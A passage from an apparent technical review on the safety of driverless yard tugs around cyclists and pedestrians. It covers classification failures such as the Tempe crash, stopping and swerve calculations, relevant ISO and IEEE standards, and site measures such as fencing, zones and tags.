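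In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and braked in time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers knew which crash they were simulating and had changed several things at once. Since the new classifier labelled her correctly, the simulation does not show whether the software would have braked in time if it had kept her earlier positions but her label had still been unstable. That case is more relevant to a yard, where a tug will certainly encounter objects its classifier cannot label.

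Driverless cars have driven much farther since then, but the Waymo crash figures in the previous section combine all kinds of crash, so they do not measure how well the cars avoid cyclists. Even a good record with cyclists on roads would not apply directly to a yard, where people cross anywhere and there may be no marked lanes. Software that predicts bicycles will follow a lane could do worse there than on the street it was written for.

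However, the fault of discarding an object's past positions when its label changes does not depend on speed or lanes. Engineers can test a tug for it by replaying a recording of a cyclist and changing the cyclist's label halfway through. If the cyclist's estimated speed then falls to zero, the tug has the same fault as Uber's car.

### Person detection in an industrial hall

Two recent studies give some indication of how well cameras detect unusual people and objects at work sites, but neither directly tested a yard vehicle encountering a type of object it was not designed for.

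*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a test at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. Three colour and depth cameras on the ceiling of an indoor laboratory were used to detect people near a robot arm. The test set contained many difficult cases, such as people partly hidden by other things or completely covered by clothing. Although the detector was designed to find people, it missed 1,897 of their 7,532 labelled appearances, or about 25%. One would not expect this rate on an ordinary shift, because the test set was made difficult, but similar failures could happen in any yard. The detector missed someone bending down to tie a shoe, for example, and someone whose body was hidden behind the box they were carrying.

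The team required fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that combining nine successive images would meet this requirement, because 0.2518⁹ is less than 0.00001. They add that this works only if the errors are independent, which is unlikely in nine successive images of someone tying a shoe. The calculation also compares a probability per group of images with a rate per hour. At ten images a second, an hour contains 4,000 groups of nine. If someone were always in view, the detector would miss them in all nine images of a group about once every 60 hours, even with independent errors.

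A more convincing remedy in the same study is a second program that detects movement by conventional image processing. Because it does not need to identify what is moving, it can detect people in poses the classifier does not recognise. The laboratory cameras are stationary, however, and on a moving tug the whole image shifts, so the program would first have to subtract the tug's own motion. The study's operating conditions also include an assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, which is reasonable for trained staff in a hall but would have to be changed for a yard with bicycles.

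### Vision-language models on logistics sites

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, may help a machine recognise objects outside its fixed list of classes. They have learned from such varied pictures and text that they can often describe an object for which nobody defined a class. In *LogiScope-VQA*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested 20 such models on 10,274 safety questions about logistics sites, covering 18 kinds of object and 20 kinds of risk. The images and video clips came mainly from surveillance cameras in the logistics parks of Cainiao, a company in the Alibaba group.

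The table compares the best score of any model with the scores of ten students without logistics experience and one specialist with more than four years in warehouse safety. The first column of scores shows the result of always giving the most frequent answer.

| Questions | Most frequent answer | Best model | Students | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 71% | 73% | 95% |
| Details of a single object | 32% | 72% | 80% | 97% |
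| Positions relative to each other | 24% | 66% | 58% | 99% |
| Correct operation of equipment | 80% | 82% | 67% | 91% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score of the models. Zhou and colleagues write that the leading models slightly outperformed the students, but the students' overall scores were slightly higher. The models had the most trouble seeing detail, partly because surveillance images are wide-angle, crowded and low in resolution. Extra time to reason helped them judge risks but hardly improved their perception.

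The scores for operating equipment are less impressive than they look, because always giving the same answer would score 80%. LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small older model, scored 82% there but only 50% overall, so it may just have tended to give the answer that was usually right.

The makers of the leading models have since released stronger ones, so these results may already be out of date. The type of test is a more lasting limitation. The models answered questions about recordings, whereas a tug needs an object's position and speed within a fraction of a second. The questions also concern listed objects and risks, and the team used an image generator to alter about 900 of its roughly 7,000 candidate images and clips because some risks were too rare. The benchmark therefore measures how well general models interpret logistics scenes, but not how often they would detect something nobody had thought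 of.

A yard operator could still use such a model where speed does not matter. The model could search the day's recordings for anything odd, such as a worker riding a pallet truck, and flag it for a person to review. A few false alarms would take up only some of the reviewer's time, but the reviewer would not be alerted to any rider the model missed.

Of the two studies, only *LogiScope-VQA* used pictures from real logistics sites, and those came from fixed cameras. Neither study used lidar or sensors on a moving machine. AWARD's track tests are closer to yard work in that respect, but the pallet that the Kamag missed was not moving. The tests therefore do not show what a yard machine does when it meets an unlisted moving object.

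### Should cyclists have a class of their own?

The League of American Bicyclists and Argo AI, a company that was developing self-driving cars, drew up guidelines for sharing roads with cyclists, which are summarised in *6 tips for autonomous cars to safely share roads with cyclists* (Wessling, 2021). They recommended a separate class for cyclists and training images that show them from every angle, including riders of recumbent and electric bicycles. They also recommended prediction models made specially for cyclists, with several possible paths for each rider. The advice was for roads, but it applies to yards as well, because cyclists there also move differently from walkers and cars.

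The Tempe collision shows that a label alone achieves little. The software had a bicycle class and used it 2.6 seconds before the impact, but then predicted that the bicycle would travel along its lane, as bicycles usually do. The guidelines seem to allow for other behaviour, since they list walking a bicycle among the ordinary behaviours that software should recognise. A separate class for cyclists is useful if its motion model covers what cyclists actually do, which may differ between a yard and a city street.

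The harder objection to adding classes is that the list will never be complete. After cyclists come cargo bikes, electric scooters and workers on pallet trucks. Each new class needs labelled examples, a motion model and tests, and the rarest types will have hardly any examples to collect. More classes also create more ways to confuse them. Four types allow 12 possible mistakes of the form "an A labelled as a B", and eight types allow 56. In a design like Uber's, where every change of label erased the object's history, a longer list of similar types could make the predictions worse, because the label would change more often.

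A cyclist class is still worth including. A tug on a site like Ludwigshafen will meet cyclists all the time, and a good cyclist model lets it anticipate a turn that measured speed alone would not reveal. But the designers also have to decide how the tug treats objects that fit none of its classes, and that decision probably matters more than adding a ninth or tenth class. The safer choice is to retain an unlabelled object's measured speed and direction, regardless of the classifier's output, and to assume that it can turn or speed up. Autoware's parallel models for pedestrians and cyclists partly do this, because a change between those two labels need not interrupt the tracking.

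A machine that brakes for unlabelled objects will sometimes brake needlessly, because these objects include flapping tarpaulins and clouds of spray, and estimates of their speed are often wrong. The cycling guidelines advise a car to slow down whenever it cannot determine how to react. If a tug does this every few minutes, the yard's operator will soon want the engineers to make it brake less readily. Uber introduced its one-second delay because of the same worry about false alarms.

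Engineers can measure how much the tug depends on its list of known object types by running the cyclist dummy past it as usual, then repeating the test with the cyclist class disabled so that the software has to treat the dummy as unknown. If the tug brakes properly in the first test but drives on in the second, it is relying on the label and will also drive on when a new type of vehicle appears in the yard.

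## Why a stop or swerve designed for walkers can fail for a cyclist

A tug can detect a cyclist, label the cyclist correctly and still hit them if its designers planned its stops and swerves for people on foot. The designers decide how wide a strip the tug monitors, how hard it brakes and how fast it drives. Settings that give the tug enough time to stop for a walker may give it too little for a cyclist, who crosses the same strip about three times as fast.

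### The stopping condition

Suppose a tug drives at speed v and monitors a strip of width M along each side of its path. Someone enters the strip at speed u, heading straight across, and reaches the tug's path after M/u seconds. The tug needs t seconds to react. If it then brakes with a constant deceleration a, it needs another v/a seconds to halt. It comes to a standstill before the person reaches its path only if

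t + v/a ≤ M/u.

If the obstacle's speed, u, doubles, it crosses the strip in half the time, so the strip has to be twice as wide to keep that time the same. The usual formula for stopping distance doesn't contain u because it assumes the obstacle is stationary.

The condition is sometimes stricter than necessary. If the person crosses far enough ahead, the tug can still be moving when they enter its path and stop before reaching them. A fast person may also have crossed before the tug arrives. But neither outcome can be assumed for a machine without object tracking.

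### Where the walking speeds come from

Designers of industrial machines usually take u, the speed at which a person approaches, from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards such as light curtains. The standard gives how far a safeguard must be from a dangerous part for the part to stop before anyone can touch it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, lists the speeds in the current edition as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a moving arm.

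That edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), calls its values "time tested and proven in practical experience". It covers safeguards for people aged 14 and over and does not consider running, jumping or falling. It warns in a note that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower. The previous edition, ISO (2010), which was in force during the AWARD tests, left out the same movements. The speeds may be well founded for a factory hall, but they do not describe cyclists in a yard.

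The 2024 edition does add something useful for vehicles, a separation distance that takes the machine's own movement into account. In simplified form, it is

S = K·T + S_M + supplements,

where K is the person's speed, T the total time the machine needs to stop, and S_M the distance it travels in that time. The supplements cover things like measurement error. K·T is the same quantity as the smallest strip width M that satisfies the stopping condition. S_M matters when the person and the machine are heading towards each other. The new formula works for any speed, but someone still has to choose K.

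Measured speeds of people on foot vary a lot. In an overview of a standard for self-driving cars, the engineering association IEEE (2022) lists averages of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s for people crossing at intersections, a maximum of 4.0 m/s for joggers in a laboratory, and 4.6 m/s for the fastest jaywalker in one study. It also lists a runner at 12.4 m/s, but this figure is of little use for designing a tug because it is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter.

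A realistic speed for a cyclist is 18 km/h (5 m/s). Mohammadi, Bianchi Piccinini and Dozza (2024), in *Understanding the interaction between cyclists and motorized vehicles at unsignalized intersections*, limited riders in a bicycle simulator to this speed, based on average speeds at a real intersection in Gothenburg. Because it is based on an average from a public road, many cyclists will be faster, and cyclists in yards may ride at different speeds.

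### AWARD's baggage tractor

The EZTow, the baggage tractor in the AWARD tests, shows why the difference in speed matters. Kivikangas and colleagues measured its reaction time as 0.3 seconds. When a pedestrian dummy entered the safety zone from behind a parked car, the tractor took 2 seconds to stop from 15 km/h, including the reaction time, which means it then slowed at an average of about 2.5 m/s². Their braking calculation used a side margin of 1.35 m, although they give the width of the monitored strip in the simulations as 1.2 m.

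A walker at 1.6 m/s crosses 1.35 m in 0.84 seconds, less than half the time the tractor needs to stop. A cyclist at 5 m/s crosses the same distance in 0.27 seconds and enters the tractor's path before braking begins, so better brakes could not prevent this. The table gives the margin each person would need with the tractor travelling at 15 km/h and braking as measured. The last column gives the highest speed at which the tractor could stop in time under a more generous design, with a 3 m margin and a deceleration of 4 m/s².

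| Person | Speed | Time to cross 1.35 m | Margin needed at 15 km/h | Highest safe speed, improved design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1.6 m/s | 0.84 s | 3.1 m | 23 km/h |
| Jogger | 4 m/s | 0.34 s | 7.9 m | 6.5 km/h |
| Cyclist | 5 m/s | 0.27 s | 9.8 m | 4.3 km/h |
| Cyclist with electric assistance | 6.9 m/s | 0.19 s | 13.7 m | 1.9 km/h |

The improved tractor could drive faster than it did in the tests and still stop for walkers. To stop for the cyclist travelling at 5 m/s, it could drive no faster than 1.2 m/s, less than walking pace.

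Kivikangas and colleagues noticed that the margin was tight even for walkers. They calculate that stopping within the walker's 0.84 seconds requires a deceleration of "a little over 4 m/s2", but their own figures give a higher value. The reaction time leaves only 0.54 seconds for braking, and a full stop from 15 km/h in that time takes about 7.7 m/s². Even without the reaction time, the result would be 5 m/s². At 4 m/s², the tractor would still be moving at about 7 km/h when the walker stepped into its path. At the walking speed of 2 m/s that the team used elsewhere to size the zone, the tractor would need 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

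The team advised raising the maximum deceleration in the tractor's settings from 3.5 to around 5.6 m/s², because a setting of 3.5 had produced an average of only 2.5. They suggested widening the side zone by about 10 cm as an alternative. Neither change satisfies the stopping condition for a walker.

The advice is better than this suggests, because many people cross far enough ahead for the tractor to stop short of them. Braking at 2.5 m/s², it stops within 4.7 m, including the reaction distance. The next table shows the distances ahead of the tractor at which its front hits someone crossing, measured from its front when they enter the margin. It assumes a tractor 2 m wide and a bicycle 1.8 m long. People who cross nearer than these distances walk or ride into the tractor's side.

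| Deceleration | Walker at 1.6 m/s | Cyclist at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 3.1 to 4.7 m ahead | 1.1 to 3.6 m ahead |
| 4 m/s² | 2.9 to 3.4 m ahead | 1.1 to 3.2 m ahead |

Harder braking shortens the dangerous stretch from 1.6 m to about half a metre for walkers, but only from 2.5 m to 2.1 m for cyclists, because most of the danger to cyclists arises before the brakes have had much effect. An engineer who tested the new setting with a walking dummy would see a large improvement and could easily assume that cyclists benefit as much.

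The stopping zone on AWARD's forklift gave less protection. Kivikangas and colleagues think it was probably only as wide as the forklift itself, which would make M zero. Under the stopping condition, the forklift would not be able to stop in time for anyone approaching from the side, at any speed.

### A swerve into the cyclist's path

This example is hypothetical because the AWARD tractors stay on their route and only brake. A tractor the size of the EZTow, 2 m wide and 3.16 m long, drives at 15 km/h without carts. An object is crossing from right to left, 10 m in front of the tractor and 6 m to the right of its centre line. The tractor will reach the crossing point in 2.4 seconds.

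If the object is a walker moving at 1.6 m/s, it will then be 2.2 m to the right of the centre line and still approaching. If the tractor drove straight on, the walker would bump into its side about half a second later. The planning software therefore shifts the tractor 2.5 m to the left, which is sensible for a walker because it leaves about 2 m between them as the tractor passes.

Now suppose that the object is really a slow cyclist, riding at 3.5 m/s (12.6 km/h). In 2.4 seconds the cyclist covers 8.4 m and ends up 2.4 m to the left of the original centre line. The tractor's centre has moved 2.5 m to the left, so the tractor now occupies the space from 1.5 to 3.5 m left of the line. The bicycle is 1.8 m long and extends from 1.5 to 3.3 m, so all of it is directly in front of the tractor. If the tractor had driven straight on, it would have missed the rear wheel by half a metre, with the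 cyclist riding away from it.

The planner needs the right speed to avoid a collision. The swerving tractor would hit a bicycle moving at roughly 10 to 16 km/h, but a cyclist at 18 km/h would already be past it. The tractor would also hit a jogger at 3.5 m/s (about 13 km/h), even though "person on foot" would be the correct label.

A tractor must also leave more room for a crossing bicycle than for a walker. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates the sideways distance needed between the centres of a vehicle and an object as half the sum of their widths plus a safety margin. The paper doesn't specify the margin. If it is 1 m, the tractor needs 2.25 m for a walker half a metre wide and 2.9 m for a crossing bicycle, which presents its full length. A planner that mistakes the bicycle for a walker would therefore pass 65 cm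 too close, even if it had measured the speed correctly.

Braking would have protected everyone in this example, because the tractor could have stopped 5 m before the crossing point. A swerve relies much more on prediction, because the tractor has to end up somewhere the person will not be.

### Emergency steering at road speeds

Developers of road vehicles have good reason to be interested in steering, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed for a sideways shift grows only in proportion to speed. Suppose a vehicle can brake at 2.5 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 2 m/s². Moving 2 m to the side takes 1.4 seconds at any speed. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 20 m during the shift but needs 39 m to stop. At 15 km/h, the shift takes 5.9 m and braking only 3.5 m. With these values, braking needs less room at any speed below about 25 km/h, which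 includes most yard driving.

In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (2026), Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues tested a car that could brake or steer within its lane. The car drove at about 50 km/h while a pedestrian dummy crossed at 1.67 m/s from behind an obstruction. The team moved the obstruction so that braking was the right response in some runs and the dummy appeared too late for braking in others. The car avoided the dummy with the intended manoeuvre in 64.7% of the braking runs and 88.2% of the steering runs. When the dummy passed close in front of the car but was not on a collision course, the car made an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre half the time.

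In further runs, the team allowed the car either only to brake or only to steer. Braking did better when the dummy was visible early, and steering did better when the obstruction was 1.5 m from the lane. At 1 m, steering avoided the dummy in only one run. Whenever steering failed, it turned a frontal collision into a side collision, which Tolksdorf and colleagues expect to be less severe. This is an advantage over braking alone, though the dummy's platform kept moving, and a person might have stopped.

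These results do not carry over to cyclists, whom Tolksdorf and colleagues leave to future work. In separate recordings, the car took about 1.5 seconds to steer 1 m sideways. In that time, a cyclist at 5 m/s covers 7.5 m and a walker covers 2.5 m, so the cyclist's position must be predicted much more accurately. A shift of 1 m is also little more than half the length of a bicycle.

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) reported even larger gains from steering in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, which simulated a car encountering a truck that blocked a T-junction. On a dry road, steering manoeuvres avoided the collision in 81% of 1,165 situations, compared with 45% for emergency braking alone. The best steering strategy reduced the average impact speed from 18.9 to 9.0 km/h.

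The simulated car drove at 30 to 72 km/h, at least twice the EZTow's speed in the tests, and was assumed to have correctly detected everything around it. The truck moved at a constant 10 km/h, so the car did not have to predict changes in its speed. In runs with one second's notice, no manoeuvre avoided the truck once friction fell below 0.3, which is between the values the study uses for snow and ice. Steering also failed in all the runs with a narrow passage, although only eight runs compared narrow and wide passages. Low friction and narrow passages both matter in a yard, where parked trailers often leave little room on either side.

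*Dodging the Moose* (2026), which reports experiments with a real car, uses a simple check that makes such limits explicit. It calculates how far the car can move sideways in a given time if it steers as quickly as possible without braking, and relates this distance to the width of the danger zone. To save computing time, the calculation assumes the car is initially driving straight ahead, so it is less accurate if the car is already turning. The same check would be useful in a tug, but the designers would have to make the danger zone wide enough for a moving bicycle.

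### Planning for everywhere a person could go

The planner can avoid guessing where the person will go by calculating the reachable area, meaning every place the person could get to in a given time, and keeping the tug out of it. If the planner assumes only a maximum speed, the reachable area is a circle around the person whose radius is that speed multiplied by the time.

In the swerve example, someone who might be moving left at any speed up to 25 km/h could be anywhere from 6 m right of the tractor's centre line to almost 11 m left of it when the tractor arrives. No swerve within a normal lane avoids this whole range, so the planner stops the tractor. Stopping is right whether the person is walking, cycling or riding a pallet truck.

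A tug that treated everyone as a potential cyclist would often have to stop for people who were nowhere near its path, and people standing at a loading dock could halt it all morning. During the 2 seconds the EZTow needs to stop, a walker with a maximum speed of 2 m/s can reach an area of about 50 square metres, while a cyclist at up to 25 km/h can reach about 600 square metres.

Designers can shrink the reachable area by accounting for how people move. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s can't reverse direction on the spot, so most of the area behind the bicycle can be excluded. But someone pushing a bicycle can turn around at once. The smaller area is therefore safe only if the tug has correctly recognised whether the person is riding or pushing, which means it depends on labels again, and the reachable area was supposed to avoid that. A reasonable compromise is to treat everyone like an unlabelled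 object, using the measured speed and direction with an allowance for turns and acceleration, and to shrink the area further only when the tracker has followed the object for long enough.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* uses reachable areas to check whether the vehicle and an object could meet. If they could, it measures urgency by calculating the smallest sideways acceleration that would avoid a collision, either by widening the existing gap or by crossing to the other side of the object. A planner could use this measure to slow down gently while an escape is still easy and brake hard only when it is becoming difficult. The calculation assumes that the object keeps its sideways speed, so it would underestimate the acceleration needed if a cyclist suddenly turned.

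### Explicit assumptions about other people

The driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), for what a vehicle may assume about other road users. The rules assign them reaction times and accelerations that count as reasonable. As Kivikangas and colleagues describe it, a driver should respond to an unexpected event ahead within two seconds and then brake moderately. A driver who doesn't is largely at fault for the accident, whatever made the vehicle in front brake.

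The AWARD team used similar assumptions for intersections. Before entering an intersection, a vehicle had to check that nobody was within the distance an approaching driver would need to stop, assuming a slow reaction of two seconds and braking at 0.3 g (about 3 m/s²). For traffic at 30 km/h, this distance is 28.5 m. The same formula gives 14 m for a cyclist at 18 km/h.

Relying on a cyclist to give way works only if the cyclist sees the vehicle and decides to brake. In the simulator study by Mohammadi and colleagues, 27 regular cyclists repeatedly approached an intersection with a driverless car coming from the right and a parked truck blocking part of the view. The distance from the intersection at which they began to brake depended on how much of the car's approach they could see and on who would arrive first. The cyclists also missed having eye contact with a driver. The car was visible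 from at least 22 m before the intersection, whereas a row of trailers might hide a tug until the last few metres. A tug maker should therefore not count on cyclists to brake in such places, even where site rules require them to give way.

A tug that follows every rule of this kind may be blameless, but it can still hit someone who reacts late. Kivikangas and colleagues make a related point that vehicles that drive closer to others for efficiency, or that imitate human drivers, will not necessarily lead to fewer deaths than in today's traffic.

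IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, is a standard for assumptions about how other road users will behave. It defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several traffic scenarios, it lists the quantities for which a developer must assume a limit. In IEEE's overview, the sample for someone crossing the road includes maximum speed, turning rate and reaction time. Pedestrians and cyclists have separate columns, but both contain the same symbols and no values. A developer can therefore assume a maximum speed of 1.6 m/s for pedestrians and 7 m/s for cyclists, but the standard doesn't include guidance on whether those are good choices.

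At the time of the January 2022 overview, IEEE knew of only two assumptions of this kind in regulations, and neither covers cyclists. A United Nations rule treated braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule allowed developers to assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². A separate guide from 2024 now describes how to find and check suitable values, according to *WG*, the web page of the responsible IEEE working group.

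The standard was written for road vehicles, so a yard operator would be using it outside its intended scope. Its main benefit in a yard would be to make the tug maker state a maximum speed for cyclists, which a buyer could compare with the speeds of bicycles on site. It does not protect against a wrong label, because the working group excluded errors of perception and prediction.

### Braking earlier and harder

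A tug that tracks objects can start to brake before a cyclist reaches its zone, but it must first identify the cyclist as a danger. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) suggests that this is much harder for crossing objects than for those straight ahead. In simulations, the paper's emergency-braking monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a braking vehicle in front, but 8,387 of 34,663 (24%) with crossing objects.

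In return, the monitor braked in only 1.1% of the crossing runs in which there was no danger. It kept false alarms rare partly by waiting for several urgent scans in a row before braking. At ten scans a second, waiting for three scans takes 0.3 seconds, during which a cyclist at 5 m/s rides 1.5 m. The designers of a slow tug might accept more false alarms to miss fewer cyclists.

Driving software sometimes fails to brake even when there is enough time. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested a version of the open-source driving software Autoware with another vehicle turning right in front of it. Autoware collided in 6 of 216 runs and did not brake in any of those six, although the required deceleration was within the testers' limits. All six runs began with little more than a second to the predicted collision. In one case,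 the software braked and avoided the collision in the first of three runs but failed to brake in the other two. The stopping condition assumes that the machine reacts every time, so engineers have to test separately whether it does, using many repetitions of short-notice situations.

Harder braking can shift or damage a yard vehicle's load. AWARD's forklift braked at an average of 3.3 m/s², which was already enough to shift its load unnecessarily. Kivikangas and colleagues recommend a wider zone in which the forklift first slows down, partly to avoid dropping or damaging its load. They consider stronger braking acceptable for the EZTow because of the kind of cargo it pulls. But in simulation the EZTow took longer to stop with a 6-tonne load behind it, so a margin based on tests without a trailer is too small for a full train of carts.

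Weather also limits braking, because tyres cannot brake harder than friction allows. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.15, a tractor can decelerate at no more than about 1.5 m/s². It would take 3.1 seconds to stop from 15 km/h, and the margin it needs for a cyclist at 5 m/s would grow from 10 m to almost 16 m.

People may not make up for this by being more careful. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*, had 54 people cross a virtual road in front of driverless vehicles. They crossed more cautiously in front of trucks than in front of cars, but less so in rain, when the trucks needed more room to brake. The trucks also hid cars in the next lane. A tug that stops correctly for one person can similarly block their view of a forklift passing on its far side.

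Driving more slowly to begin with avoids most of these difficulties, because it shortens the stop without shaking the load or relying on a prediction. A tug can slow down whenever something blocks its view to the side, as Kivikangas and colleagues suggest, or the operator can set a lower speed limit for that part of the yard. In some places even this is not enough. If only 1.5 m separates a row of trailers from the side of the tractor, a cyclist coming out at 5 m/s is in its path after 0.3 seconds, which is as long as the tractor takes to react. No driving speed satisfies the stopping condition there, so the operator has to keep cyclists out of the gap, move the lane away from the trailers or install a sensor that can see behind them.

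## Restricting the yard so that less has to be foreseen

The operator can remove some conditions from the yard instead of preparing a machine for all of them. If no cyclist can get into a lane, a tug there needs neither a cyclist class nor a 10 m margin. Removing conditions also helps against dangers that nobody has thought of. Malm and colleagues write that a risk from an unidentified hazard is not under control unless a system-wide solution, such as automation inside an isolated area, eliminates it anyway. For example, a fence keeps out a worker riding a pallet truck even if no designer knew that workers do this.

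The measures, roughly from strongest to weakest, are full separation, zones with different rules, speed limits, separate routes for walkers and cyclists, tags that people wear, and fixed sensors that cover blind spots.

### Full separation

In a fully separated area, the machines stop and switch to manual mode if anyone enters. Malm and colleagues think the risk assessment for such an area can be modest if the access rules have no exceptions.

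Machines still make mistakes inside the fence, but people are out of their way. On 17 June 2021, a software fault at the port of Auckland caused an automated straddle carrier, a tall vehicle that holds a container between its legs, to hit a stacked container with the one it was carrying. According to Port Technology's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations* (2021), the port said its geofence, a boundary defined in software, had kept everyone out of danger. The port still suspended automated operation because it believed a repeat could put someone at risk.

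RNZ's *Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback* describes another incident at the port, in which the control system became overloaded and a carrier weighing about 70 tonnes went straight ahead instead of turning left. It went over a low retaining wall and stopped after hitting a container. To protect people outside, a boundary has to hold the machine in as well as keep people out.

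Fencing a yard does not control the weather either. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* describes a collision at an Australian mine where, according to the company, rain had made the road slick. One truck was carrying ore at 27 km/h and the other was travelling empty at 14 km/h. No one was injured because no workers were there.

People will still have to enter the restricted area at some point, though. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, from the regulator WorkSafe Western Australia, describes two driverless trucks that stopped, as designed, when a communications trailer failed. Two operators went to recover them, and the trucks drove forward while the operators were trying to board. Malm and colleagues warn that software alone may fail to lock a machine in place, so a lockout needs a physical device.

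### Zones and the two standards

ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. Its current edition, the second (ISO, 2023), distinguishes several kinds of zone. The table's examples of these zones are invented.

| Zone | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confined | Enclosed to prevent access by anyone | A fenced container stack with driverless carriers |
| Restricted | Enclosed to keep out unauthorised people | A loading area behind a badge-controlled gate |
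| Operating hazard | Part of the operating area where people can be exposed to a hazard | A narrow passage beside a dock |
| Public | Open to people without specific training, instruction or awareness | A car park outside the gate |

The standard does not cover the additional hazards of public zones or public roads. A fenced yard may still be a public zone. If visiting lorry drivers and cyclists enter without instruction, the yard resembles a public zone in the most important respect. An operator who wants to rely on the standard therefore has to control entry and tell everyone who enters about the driverless trucks.

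ISO 3691-4 gives the manufacturer fixed requirements for the truck and specifies how to prepare the zones. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a testing company's summary of the first edition, counts 27 safety functions. Braking and person detection both need performance level d. A truck may travel at its rated speed if it has more than half a metre free ahead and on both sides and its person detection is active. It may travel at only 0.3 m/s when the detection is muted, and the place then becomes an operating hazard zone that needs floor markings or extra warnings.

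The first edition required a truck to stop before touching a stationary person. TÜV Rheinland lists people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path as out of scope, so a truck could meet the requirement and still hit a cyclist riding out from between two trailers. The second edition revised many requirements, but it contains none for towed trailers and defines the ground as a level, smooth, prepared surface. A yard tug on a potholed ramp therefore needs a further assessment.

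ISO 17757 (ISO, 2019) covers driverless earth-moving and mining machines, together with the systems and infrastructure they depend on. ISO confirmed this edition in 2024 and considers many of its provisions applicable to similar machines on other worksites. *Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* (Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues, 2021) explains that a risk assessment of the actual site determines what each safety function must achieve, as the standard sets no fixed performance levels. People and driven machines may work alongside the driverless ones in an "autonomous operating zone" if an access control system monitors them.

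A buyer can check a truck against definite numbers in ISO 3691-4, but those numbers are based on a certain kind of area. An assessment under ISO 17757 can include cyclists and steep ramps, but only if the assessors think of them. Tiusanen and colleagues would also like more guidance on how to divide decisions between the machine and the central system that supervises it.

### Why 1.2 m/s is hard to apply outdoors

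A low speed limit helps against every kind of obstacle, including those nobody has listed. However, Malm and colleagues find that the typical limit in restricted areas, 1.2 m/s, is too slow for many outdoor machines to be productive. At that speed, a tug takes 14 minutes to cover a kilometre, instead of 4 minutes at 15 km/h, so the operator would need about three and a half times as many tugs to do the same amount of driving. Drivers behind the tugs would probably overtake them, as they did with AWARD's faster vehicles.

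Malm and colleagues therefore rely more on system-level measures such as access control. Their example has three closed areas. In two of them, the machine drives slowly enough to stop within the 4 m range of a level d sensor. In the third, it drives faster and uses a pair of longer-range, lower-grade sensors that together reach only level c. The designers accept the lower level because the sensors will rarely have to protect anyone there.

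That reasoning depends on how people use the area. If cyclists find a way in and start using it as a short cut, the sensors will have to protect someone every day, and level c may no longer be enough. The machine will not have changed, so its maker may never hear about the problem.

### Separate routes, tags and fixed sensors

A separate path keeps cyclists away from tugs except where their routes cross, and the operator can more easily install a barrier or lower the speed limit at four crossings than along 2 km of road. Figures from public roads suggest that crossings need special attention. Malm and colleagues cite 26 accidents involving self-driving cars in California, 23 of which happened at intersections. In most of them, however, the damage was to the rear of a car, and there are no adequate statistics for yard machines, so the proportion at crossings may be quite different in yards.

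A tag is a small device that lets the control system locate its wearer. The system can then keep machines at a distance or reserve an area for that person. This works around corners and in the dark, but a flat battery or a delayed signal can let a machine get too close. Tags also protect only the people who wear them, so they suit permanent staff much better than visitors.

Fixed cameras and laser scanners can detect people who carry no device. Fraunhofer IML's *SaLsA* describes a German research project that planned to use these sensors to detect pedestrians between containers. A vehicle must drive very slowly past a gap between containers and may drive fast only if a sensor reliably confirms that nobody is there. Under this rule, a sensor failure slows vehicles down but does not make the gap more dangerous. The description gives the project's aims but no test results.

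Linde Material Handling went further in the KAnIS project, in which a forklift avoided a dummy hidden behind a wall after another forklift had shared its detections. The forklifts and fixed scanners send their detections over a private 5G network to an on-site computer, which merges them into one list and sends it back to all the trucks. The demonstration shows that this can work, but not how often it fails. If the list shows nothing in an area, the area may be empty or the scanner may be dirty, so the trucks need information on which scanners are working before they can treat the area as clear.

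A scanner that covers the last 10 m of a gap would give AWARD's baggage tractor just about enough warning of a cyclist riding at 5 m/s. The cyclist covers half a metre of that distance during each tenth of a second of network delay.

Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics*, tried an indoor system of this type in a truck factory. Their design also allows for sensors and software on the robots, partly in case the connection or the fixed equipment fails. They consider perception shared between vehicles and roadside sensors promising but at an early stage, since most systems are limited to small set-ups.

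### Zones that move with people

A static safety zone slows machines down even when nobody is there. A dynamic zone surrounds each person and moves with them. Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues used a simulation to compare the two in *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans*.

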